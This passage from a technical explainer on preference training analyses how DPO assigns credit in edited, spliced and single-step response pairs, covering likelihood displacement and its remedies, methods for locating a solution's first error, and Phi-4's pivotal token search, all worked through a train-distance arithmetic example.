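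$$m = \beta\big[\underbrace{\rho(u)-\rho(u)}_{\text{prefix}} + \underbrace{\rho(z^+\mid u)-\rho(z^-\mid u)}_{\text{changed segment}} + \underbrace{\rho(v^+\mid u,z^+)-\rho(v^-\mid u,z^-)}_{\text{suffix}}\big]$$

The prefix terms cancel for any policy weights, so their gradients cancel too, and DPO gives the shared "60×3=180" no credit or blame. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) make the same point in *TPO* about solutions that branch from a common beginning. They consider it a drawback because shared steps leave a smaller margin between the responses. For credit assignment it is an advantage, because the shared steps drop out without weakening the signal from the other steps.

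The probability of the prefix can still change during training. All positions use the same weights, so an update from the second step may also raise or lower the probability of the first.

An identical suffix does not cancel in the DPO loss, because the policy conditions on a different history in each response. The terms $\rho(v \mid u,z^+)$ and $\rho(v \mid u,z^-)$ are therefore different functions of the weights. Both are zero before training, but their gradients already differ.

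### The push on each token

For one pair, a step of training moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The factor in front is the same for every token in the pair, so it can't distinguish the correction from anything else. The differences come from the brackets. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the log probability of token $a$ pushes on the logits as follows:

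$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \ell_k} = \begin{cases} 1-\pi(a) & \text{if } k = a \\ -\pi(k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A token that the policy already expects gets a small push, and a surprising one gets a push of nearly 1.

If we treat each number as one token, the weaker policy in the train example might give "80" a probability of 0.7 and "90" a probability of 0.3 after "40×2=". The chosen response then pushes the logit of "80" up by 0.3. The rejected response pushes the logit of "90" down and the logit of "80" up by another 0.7. The net push is +1 on "80" and −1 on "90", whatever the starting probabilities.

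In the spliced pair, the chosen response has "90" after "180+", but after the corrected step the policy might give "90" a probability of only 0.01 and "80" a probability of 0.95. Training then pushes "90" up by 0.99 and "80" down by 0.95. The rejected response has the same "90" after the wrong step, where its probability is 0.95, so training pushes it down there by only 0.05. The inconsistent number therefore gets about as strong a push as the correction. The chosen response alone pushes the inconsistent number three times as hard, 0.99 against 0.3, but the rejected response adds to the push for the corrected "80".

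The table gives the net push at each position on the number in the chosen response, assuming the policy assigns probabilities of 0.95 to 0.97 to the other correct continuations.

| Kind of pair | After "40×2=" | After "180+" | After the last "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced | "80": +1.00 | "90": +0.99 | "270": +0.03 |
| Regenerated | "80": +1.00 | "80": +0.05 | "260": +0.05 |
| Single-step | "80": +1.00 | none | none |

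If the logits in each context could move independently, equal pushes on them would at first raise the log probability of the inconsistent "90" about three times as fast as that of the corrected "80". The probability of "90" would still rise much more slowly than that of "80", because it starts at 0.01, so a short training run might do little visible harm. A long run is riskier, because taking "80" from 0.7 to certainty adds only 0.36 to the log ratio of the chosen response, while taking "90" from 0.01 to certainty would add 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20, and the correction can supply very little of that. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove more generally that a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean that people prefer the model's answers more often.

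In the regenerated pair, nearly all of the push lands on the multiplication because the policy already assigns high probability to the continuation of either version. Longer suffixes contain some less predictable words, which get larger pushes. But if the policy itself wrote the suffix, these pushes average to zero and only add noise to the first update. For example, a token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of +0.05 the 95% of the time that the policy writes it, and −0.95 the other 5%. The average is no longer exactly zero once the policy has changed, or if the trainer keeps only the pairs in which the corrected version succeeds. With that filtering, the suffix also trains the policy to prefer continuations that reach the right answer.

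With the single-step pair, the loss directly trains only the model's prediction of the changed number. If the step differed in several words, it would have a small version of the suffix problem, because the later words in the step would follow different earlier words.

### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can decrease while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

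Edited pairs came under suspicion early. Pal and colleagues, in a 2024 paper called *Smaug*, found that chosen responses lost probability under DPO when the two responses in each pair had a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one into the other. Their explanation concerns the suffix. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked it out token by token for two responses that differ at one position. In their simplified model, a push on a suffix token after one history carries over in full to the same position after the other. The network does see two nearly identical texts, so this is a reasonable extreme case. The net push on token $k$ in the suffix is then the difference between its two probabilities:

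$$\text{push on } k = \pi(k \mid \text{rejected history}) - \pi(k \mid \text{chosen history})$$

The sentence about the dog has almost the same probability in both responses, so the gradients from its two copies nearly cancel. This is another reason to keep the old suffix when nothing in it depends on the edit.

Pal and colleagues assume that each suffix token is at least as likely after the chosen segment as after the rejected one. Under that assumption, Yuan and colleagues prove that the correction becomes more likely and no later token does, with a larger total decrease for a longer suffix. The assumption fits pairs made by damaging a good response. Suppose the chosen response is the correct solution, ending in "180+80=260", and someone creates the rejected one by changing only "40×2=80" to "40×2=90". The "80" in the last line has a probability of 0.95 after the correct step and perhaps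 0.05 after the wrong one, so the net push on it is −0.90, which makes the policy less likely to finish a correct solution correctly.

The spliced train pair is the reverse case, because the editor started from a bad response and kept a suffix written to follow the error. The net push on the inconsistent "90" is 0.95 − 0.01 = +0.94. The chosen response becomes more likely partly because the policy is learning to write a line that contradicts the one before. A rising chosen probability therefore does not prove that the policy is learning the right thing from an edited pair.

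For responses that differ in more complicated ways, Yuan and colleagues give a general condition. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two log probabilities, one small update gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, the inner product, is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. They call this gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient. If the gradients have lengths 3 and 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the inner product is 10.8. The chosen response then changes by −1.8 and the rejected one by −5.2, in units of $C$, so the margin grows while both fall. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, the chosen response would rise by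 3.

One experiment tested the effect of a suffix by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one version, the two responses were "Positive" and "Negative". In others, the label was followed by the word "sentiment" or the phrase "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response gained probability in the one-word version but lost probability with either suffix, and it lost more with the longer one. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some of the words shared by both responses had a cosine similarity close to 1.

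This is good evidence that shared words after an edit can lower the total probability of the chosen response. The explanation is less certain. Yuan and colleagues note that their own condition for such a fall did not hold in the two suffix versions, possibly because the one-step approximation was too rough. They also plotted the probability of the whole response, not of the label word, so the label could have become more likely while the words after it lowered the total.

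DPO also tended to lower the probabilities of both whole responses in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they trained on ordinary pairs of summaries. This decline may take time to develop. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) reports that the implicit reward of the chosen response rose briefly, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, and suggests that interference between pairs is one cause of later falls.

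### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference policy:

$$m_{\text{DPOP}} = m - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues used $\lambda = 50$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a drop of 1 in the log probability of the chosen response then lowers the margin by 5, and the log probability of the rejected response would have to fall by a further 50 to offset this. In their summarization runs, DPOP made the chosen responses more likely.

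DPOP has a mixed effect on output quality. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with half a billion parameters scored 29.0% on GSM8K with DPOP and 27.5% with DPO. On an instruction-following test, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with DPOP, scoring 72.5 against 72.7. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model compares the answers with GPT-4's, all three had a lower length-adjusted win rate with DPOP than with DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 15.9% with DPOP and 21.7% with DPO, compared with 18.8% before preference training. But on tests of knowledge and common sense, DPO lowered the average score of all three models by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while DPOP raised it by about 1. DPOP seems to prevent damage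 partly by keeping the policy from learning much about style.

The penalty has another limitation for edited pairs because it applies to the whole chosen response. In the spliced train pair, it protects the inconsistent "90" as much as the corrected "80". The penalty is therefore useful only if the edited response is good throughout, which also matters for the anchored objectives that some editing methods use.

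### Which kind of similarity matters

Razin and colleagues doubt that edit distance is the right measure. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large collection of model-written answers, by several measures of similarity. They took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in each ranking and trained three models on each subset. Edit distance did not predict which subsets would lower the probability of the chosen responses. That probability rose for almost all of the subsets selected by edit distance.

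Their own measure did predict it. As a model reads a response, it produces a list of numbers at each position, called a hidden embedding, from which it calculates the next token's logits. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with embeddings in place of gradients. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response.

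These results don't show that one-word edits are harmless. UltraFeedback's answers were not made by editing one another, so even its closest pairs are probably far less alike than a spliced pair. In a spliced pair, $H^+$ and $H^-$ are almost equal, so the score is close to zero. The score is higher when the rejected response is much longer and lower when the chosen one is. How much training harms the suffix would depend on small differences that a sum over the whole response may hide.

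In another experiment, Razin and colleagues removed the suffix. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, so the probability of the response was the probability of the changed token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but there the gains went to variants such as "yes". Each figure reflects the largest drop at any point in training, averaged over ten runs.

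This conflicts with the one-word result from GPT-2, and with the calculation that gives "80" a net push of +1. The calculation treats each logit as if it could move separately, but a network computes them all from one hidden embedding. Each token has an unembedding $W$, a fixed-length list of numbers, and its logit is the inner product of $W$ with the hidden embedding. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the logits of other tokens too. Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (0.9, −0.5) for "Never" and (−0.5, 1) for "Yes". Then $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$ is (0.1, 0.5), and adding it to the hidden embedding raises the logit of "No" by 0.1 and that of "Yes" by 0.45. "Yes" gains more because the subtraction removes most of what "No" and "Never" share, and the remainder points more towards "Yes" than towards "No".

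Single-step pairs can therefore still cause displacement, even when they contain only the correction. Two numbers that could fill the same blank may have quite similar representations in the network. It would be easy to check whether training on such a pair raises the probability of "80" or of a third number, because the policy's probabilities for all of them are available at that position.

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe requests, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall. It also raised refusal rates more than adding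 a standard term to the loss for imitating the chosen answers did.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that displacement is especially harmful in mathematics, because only a few responses are correct and the lost probability is therefore less likely to shift to another correct one. But DPO doesn't always harm mathematical performance. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on good UltraFeedback pairs, and its GSM8K score rose from 76.8% to 80.4%.

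### The role of the rejected response

Cho and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the logarithm. The log probability of the chosen response can never rise above zero, but that of the rejected response can fall without limit, so DPO can always increase the margin by making the rejected response even less likely. In the train pair, too, the net push on the wrong product stays at −1 however unlikely that product becomes, and only the shared factor $\sigma(-m)$ slows the fall in its probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a related problem in vision-language models, where a rejected response that is already easy to recognize as bad can leave a large and noisy gradient even when the loss is small.

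Cho and colleagues' remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. An equal mixture can never fall below half the reference probability. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero then adds at most $\beta \log 2$ to the margin, which is 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and the rest has to come from the chosen response. Bounded-DPO scored 29.95% on GSM8K, ahead of both DPO and DPOP, and 74.3 on the instruction-following test with the 7-billion-parameter model. The gains are small and come from one run per setting. On the spliced train pair, the method could do harm because it relies more on raising the probability of a chosen response that contains a mistake.

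Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. They scored five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model and built pairs from different quality levels. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best available raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always the chosen one, changing the rejected answer moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Much of the DPO update may still go toward making the rejected response less likely, even if the model learns little from which bad response it is.

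This matters for partial edits, which usually start from a flawed response and improve one part of it. The edited response may still be mediocre, and choosing it teaches the policy its remaining weaknesses wherever they don't cancel in the loss. Shared prefixes do cancel, so single-step pairs avoid this problem. Pan and colleagues also show that DPO has nothing to learn when chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution. Near-identical pairs can still provide a signal, because if correct products are always chosen and wrong ones always rejected, the two distributions are quite different at the product, however many other words the responses share. Pan and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the two responses are independent, and those in an edited pair are not.

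*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The first part accounts for most of the policy's movement towards its training targets. Later in training, the second part affects behaviour outside the training distribution, which may help explain why DPO generalizes better than imitation alone.

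### The whole response and the corrected word

Most of these studies measured the total probability of a response, which a few tokens can lower a lot. Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, then compared the probability of each token with its probability under the reference policy. Most log ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was typically around −10, meaning the token had become about 22,000 times less likely. They conclude that a few outliers account for much of the displacement, and that this is how DPO can improve a model's output while making the chosen responses less likely.

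Suppose the probability of the corrected "80" rises from 0.7 to 0.95 while one word in the suffix becomes an outlier of this kind. The correction adds 0.31 to the log probability of the response, and the outlier subtracts 10. On a plot, the total would look like a severe failure, even though the policy had learned the multiplication.

Im and colleagues reduce the outliers with a penalty on changes in the combined probability of the two responses, averaged over length. This raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.7% to 25.0%, and its average on the general benchmarks went from 3.3 points below the untrained model to 3.0 points above. They used ordinary pairs, so their results don't show whether the outliers in an edited pair would fall on the correction, on words that depend on it or on unrelated words. Recording the log ratio separately for the prefix, the changed segment and the suffix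 would show this, and it needs no computation beyond what DPO already does.

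## Finding the segment that deserves the blame

An editor must first choose which segment of a response to change. That choice was easy in the train example because the policy's chance of success drops sharply at the response's only multiplication error. In many responses, the first false statement and the largest drop in the chance of success are in different places, and methods for finding a segment differ in which of the two they are designed to locate.

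### False statements and falls in value

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines an erroneous step as one whose conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the text before it. Every prefix that includes that step counts as erroneous, so the label on a failed solution switches from correct to incorrect and never back. This rule removes the need to grade later steps such as "180+90=270", where the arithmetic is correct but comes after an error. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of error-finding in the sciences and logic, requires finding only the first error for the same reason.

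Value can recover after a mistake. The reasoning models that Lee and colleagues trained sometimes stated a wrong answer, reconsidered and finished with the right one. Labeling everything after the first mistake as part of the failure would mislabel the recovery.

Suppose the policy tries the train problem again, and this time decides to work in minutes. The values here are illustrative.

| Step | Sound? | Value before | Value after |
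|---|---|---|---|
| "Convert the speeds to km per minute." | Yes | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| "60÷60=1, and 1×180=180." | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "40÷60=0.67." | No, it is rounded | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "0.67×120=80.4, so 260.4 km." | Follows from the rounding | 0.05 | 0 |

The first false statement is in the third step, but the value falls most at the first step, which contains no mistake, because this policy is bad at fractions. The first false statement and the largest fall in value can also be in different places for other reasons. If a solution wrongly mentions "6 hours in all" and never uses the number, the false statement barely lowers the value. On a problem that the policy almost never solves, the value starts close to zero, so it cannot fall much even if the second line contains an obvious error.

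Some labeling instructions group false statements and unsuitable choices together. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts Uesato and colleagues' definition of a "significant error" as a step that is either incorrect or makes the right solution unreachable unless the writer revises it. The difference matters for editing because it determines what can replace the segment. The correction to a false statement holds for any model, while an unsuitable choice can only be replaced with something this particular policy handles better.

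### Human labels on spans and steps

Wu and colleagues gave annotators a question, some reference passages and one model response. The annotators marked the errors in the response and rewrote it to fix them, so each example includes both the error locations and an edited response. This took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per example, the same as comparing four responses in pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

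Since people can't label every response during training, Wu and colleagues trained reward models on about 2,800 labeled examples. Their factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and often misclassified sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. The model for irrelevance and repetition classified 69.6% of the smaller units correctly. A reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences predicted only 57.2% of comparisons, while a model for missing information alone predicted 70.9%. Narrow questions about faults seem easier to answer consistently than a question about overall quality.

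The policy trained on these localized rewards made fewer errors of all three types than one trained on overall preferences. Annotators comparing whole answers preferred the first policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The feedback used to train the two policies differed in both type and location.

A separate experiment on toxic text better isolates the effect of where the reward is placed. Wu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity classifier and rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the score of the text so far. These rewards telescope, so their sum equals a single reward at the end, up to a constant. Sentence-level rewards reduced the average toxicity of the worst of four samples from 0.192 to 0.081, while the single reward reduced it to 0.130. The text was also more fluent than with the single reward, by the usual automatic measure.

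For mathematics, the usual unit is the reasoning step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labelers saw a problem, its final answer and a solution from a model based on GPT-4. They marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, so some disagreement was acceptable.

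A neutral label could mean that a step was valid but a poor suggestion, which would suit the conversion to minutes. But Lightman and colleagues got the best results by treating neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, which discards the distinction. The labelers also couldn't know which valid steps a particular policy would handle badly.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model. To avoid labeling obvious mistakes, they selected solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model. In a simulation with smaller models, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. When the full-scale reward model chose among many sampled solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent school and competition exams, it picked a correct one for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained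 only on final answers.

About 5% of PRM800K came from an earlier phase in which labelers graded several alternatives at each step. A right alternative and a wrong one at the same step would form a ready-made single-step pair. Lightman and colleagues stopped collecting multiple alternatives because they were often repetitive and the labelers spent too long on uninteresting solutions.

### Judge models

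A language model can replace the labeler. Given the problem and the numbered steps, it identifies the first wrong step or indicates that it found none. This may take only one model call per solution. It doesn't require a known answer, so it also works for essays and factual text. In InT, described in the credit section, the policy judges its own solutions.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy to judge its own factual claims. The policy splits a response into sentences, extracts the claims and checks each one against retrieved documents. A string-matching procedure then finds the words in the response that correspond to each claim, and the last of those words receives the reward. With this training, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's claims on three datasets rose from 63.9% to 68.6%.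 On biographies, the share of questions the model answered fell from 84% to 79%, so it may have improved there partly by declining harder questions.

Judges are less reliable when the question is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the steps of a system that searches for information before answering. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50 runs. A further audit with a frontier model measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added "new useful information". An editor who relied on those reasoning labels would often change a segment that another judge considered fine.

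### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. Given a problem, its known answer and a solution split into steps, a second model, the completer, continues the solution several times from each step. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is "correct" if any of them do. The soft label therefore estimates the completer's value for each prefix, and the hard label is an attempt to turn that value into a judgment of the step.

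That conversion can mislabel both false and correct steps. Suppose the completer recovers from the false step "40×2=90" in 5% of attempts. With eight continuations, there is a 34% chance that at least one succeeds and the step is labeled "correct". If a problem is so hard that the completer solves it from a correct step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is labeled "incorrect".

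Shao and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels based on four continuations from their 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, probably because lucky recoveries became more common. PPO with step-by-step rewards learned from the labels still raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for PPO with a reward model that scored only the result.

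The number of continuations grows with the number of steps. Sampling eight from each step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations before training begins. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. If any continuation from the middle of the solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. For 16 steps, this takes about four rounds, or 32 continuations. The search relies on the assumption that no continuation succeeds from a prefix that contains an error.

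Comparing each step's success rate with that of the prefix before it gives a closer measure of credit. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) does this for models that write software tests. Human reviewers changed 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%. Because they were correcting existing labels, agreement was probably somewhat higher than it would have been with independent labeling.

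### How often the location is right

*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error or found none. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the exact first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a sound one, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on different kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives the F1 scores.

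| Source of step labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

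Rollout labels work best on easy problems and fail on olympiad problems, as the calculation with 5% success rates suggests. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on the new rollout data accepted 41.3% of sound solutions. The judge-trained model accepted 97.1% but found 24.7% of the first errors. Rollouts and the judge labeled the same solutions, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. The human labels covered different solutions, so part of their advantage could come from the solutions rather than the labels.

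Shao and colleagues had found the opposite, with their rollout labels beating PRM800K on MATH. But they tested whether a reward model could choose a good solution from many, and graded only the final answer. In Zhang and colleagues' version of that test, rollout labels also did slightly better than human labels (65.9% against 64.9%). A reward model can do well on this test without finding errors, because a solution with faulty steps can still reach the correct answer. The ProcessBench annotators found faulty steps in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH.

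Several process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of responses. An editor who trusted these scores would often rewrite "180+90=270" and leave the wrong product alone. This looks like the "explaining away" problem from the credit section.

Zhang and colleagues responded by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels. Trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 and their 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9.

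These scores don't carry over to harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collected recent open-ended problems and frontier models' solutions to them, with more than 500 hours of human labeling. On the same task of finding the first error, the 72-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Newer training methods haven't removed the need for step labels either. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen reward model from January 2025 still had the highest overall ProcessBench score of the models compared, and a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low. Today's frontier models are much better at mathematics than the judges of 2025, so they should find more errors, but the solutions they write are also harder to check.

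### Pivotal token search

Microsoft used rollouts to build preference pairs for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, call the method pivotal token search. It looks for single tokens that greatly change the chance of a correct answer.

The search starts with questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code with tests, and keeps those the model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. Large changes in the chance of success are rare outside that range, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time can't lose much at any token, and one that succeeds 98% of the time seldom does.

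Next, the search takes a complete response and estimates the chance of success before and after it, by sampling continuations and checking their answers. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, $p_{\text{gap}}$, the search stops. Otherwise it splits the response in two and repeats the test on each part. It stops splitting a part when that part changes the chance by less than $p_{\text{gap}}$ or contains only one token. A single token that changes the chance by at least $p_{\text{gap}}$ is called pivotal.

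On the original failed train response, with a threshold of 0.2, the search would start with the whole response, over which the chance falls from 0.60 to 0. If it splits the response after "60×3=180", the chance changes by only 0.05 in the first part, so the search discards that part. In the second part, the chance falls from 0.65 to 0, so the search keeps dividing it until it reaches the token "90", where the chance falls from 0.65 to 0.05. It discards the last line, where the chance falls by only 0.05.

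The prompt and everything before the pivotal token then become the prompt of a single-step preference pair. The chosen response is a single token that raises the chance of success, here "80", and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it, here "90". Both tokens can come from continuations that the search has already sampled from the model.

Abdin and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a GPT-4o solution that starts with a 31% chance of success. The token "negative" raises the chance sharply, and "(a" then lowers it, but the final answer is still correct, so ordinary DPO could use the whole solution as the chosen response. GPT-4o gave "negative" a probability of 0.31 and "(a" a probability of 0.12. By the formula from the previous section, the harmful token "(a" would get a larger push on its logit than "negative" would, 0.88 compared with 0.69.

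That example also shows how the search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance of success and another in the same part of the response lowers it by the same amount, the chance is equal at both ends and the search skips both tokens. Abdin and colleagues note that the search finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves mostly in one direction. Sampling noise can also create an apparent change where there is none. With 30 continuations at each end and a constant 50% chance of success, the two estimates would differ by 0.2 or more about 15% of the time.

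### What the Phi-4 ablation can show

Phi-4 went through imitation training, then a round of DPO on about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from pivotal token search, and then a second round on about 850,000 pairs of full responses. Abdin and colleagues also tried the second round without the first.

| Test | Imitation only | Pivotal tokens | Full responses only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
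| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard, chat graded by a model | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Pivotal tokens account for the whole gain on MATH. On GPQA, the two rounds help about equally when used alone, and more when combined. The rise of almost 10 points on ArenaHard is more surprising, because nearly all the pairs in the pivotal round differed in a single token and carried no label for chat quality.

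The two rounds differ in more than location. The first round took its labels from continuations checked against known answers, while in the second GPT-4o judged accuracy, style and detail. The full responses came from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo as well as Phi-4, so many of them were off-policy. The first round concentrated on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions of moderate difficulty, and the second used a broad mix of instructions. Any of these differences could explain the result on MATH. A fair test of location would compare single-token pairs with pairs of complete responses, using the same questions, sampled continuations and answer checker for both. The published ablation doesn't include that comparison, so it shows that the whole recipe works but not how much is due to finding the right token.

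### Valid choices that suit the model badly

Abdin and colleagues remark that pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes". In one of their examples, the model can solve an equation with fractions by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but the model reaches the right answer more reliably when it cross-multiplies. In a physics question, the choice is between "the" and "that" after "Given", which lead to different continuations of the sentence.

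A human labeler or a judge looking for the first error would not flag these tokens. The labels are also specific to one policy at one point in training. If later training makes the model good with denominators, the old pair will still steer it away from a method that has become harmless. Correctness labels stay valid longer because "40×2=90" is wrong for every model.

The choice of pair also affects what the policy learns. In the solution that uses minutes, a pivotal pair would teach the policy not to convert the speeds. Its score would rise, but it would be no better at fractions, and in later rounds it would write fewer solutions that give it practice with them. A pair at "40÷60=0.67" would address the fraction directly, though it might raise the score less. A pivotal pair is probably the better choice for a model about to go into use, but it would be less suitable for teaching a skill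 that some problems require.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Neither kind of single-step pair gives the shared prefix credit. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward it. Of the 3,000 failed solutions they examined, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct prefix made up 34% of the steps.

They also tested whether these prefixes were worth keeping. On 8 of 30 hard competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts, but at least one continuation from a correct prefix succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sampled 32 continuations from every prefix, up to 1,024 per problem. If every attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, with or without a prefix, all 32 attempts would fail 94% of the time, but at least one of 1,024 would succeed 87% of the time.

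Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) is a variant of GRPO. A process reward model scores each step of a failed solution, and VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. Tokens in a correct solution get a credit of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and tokens from the error onward get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average credit.

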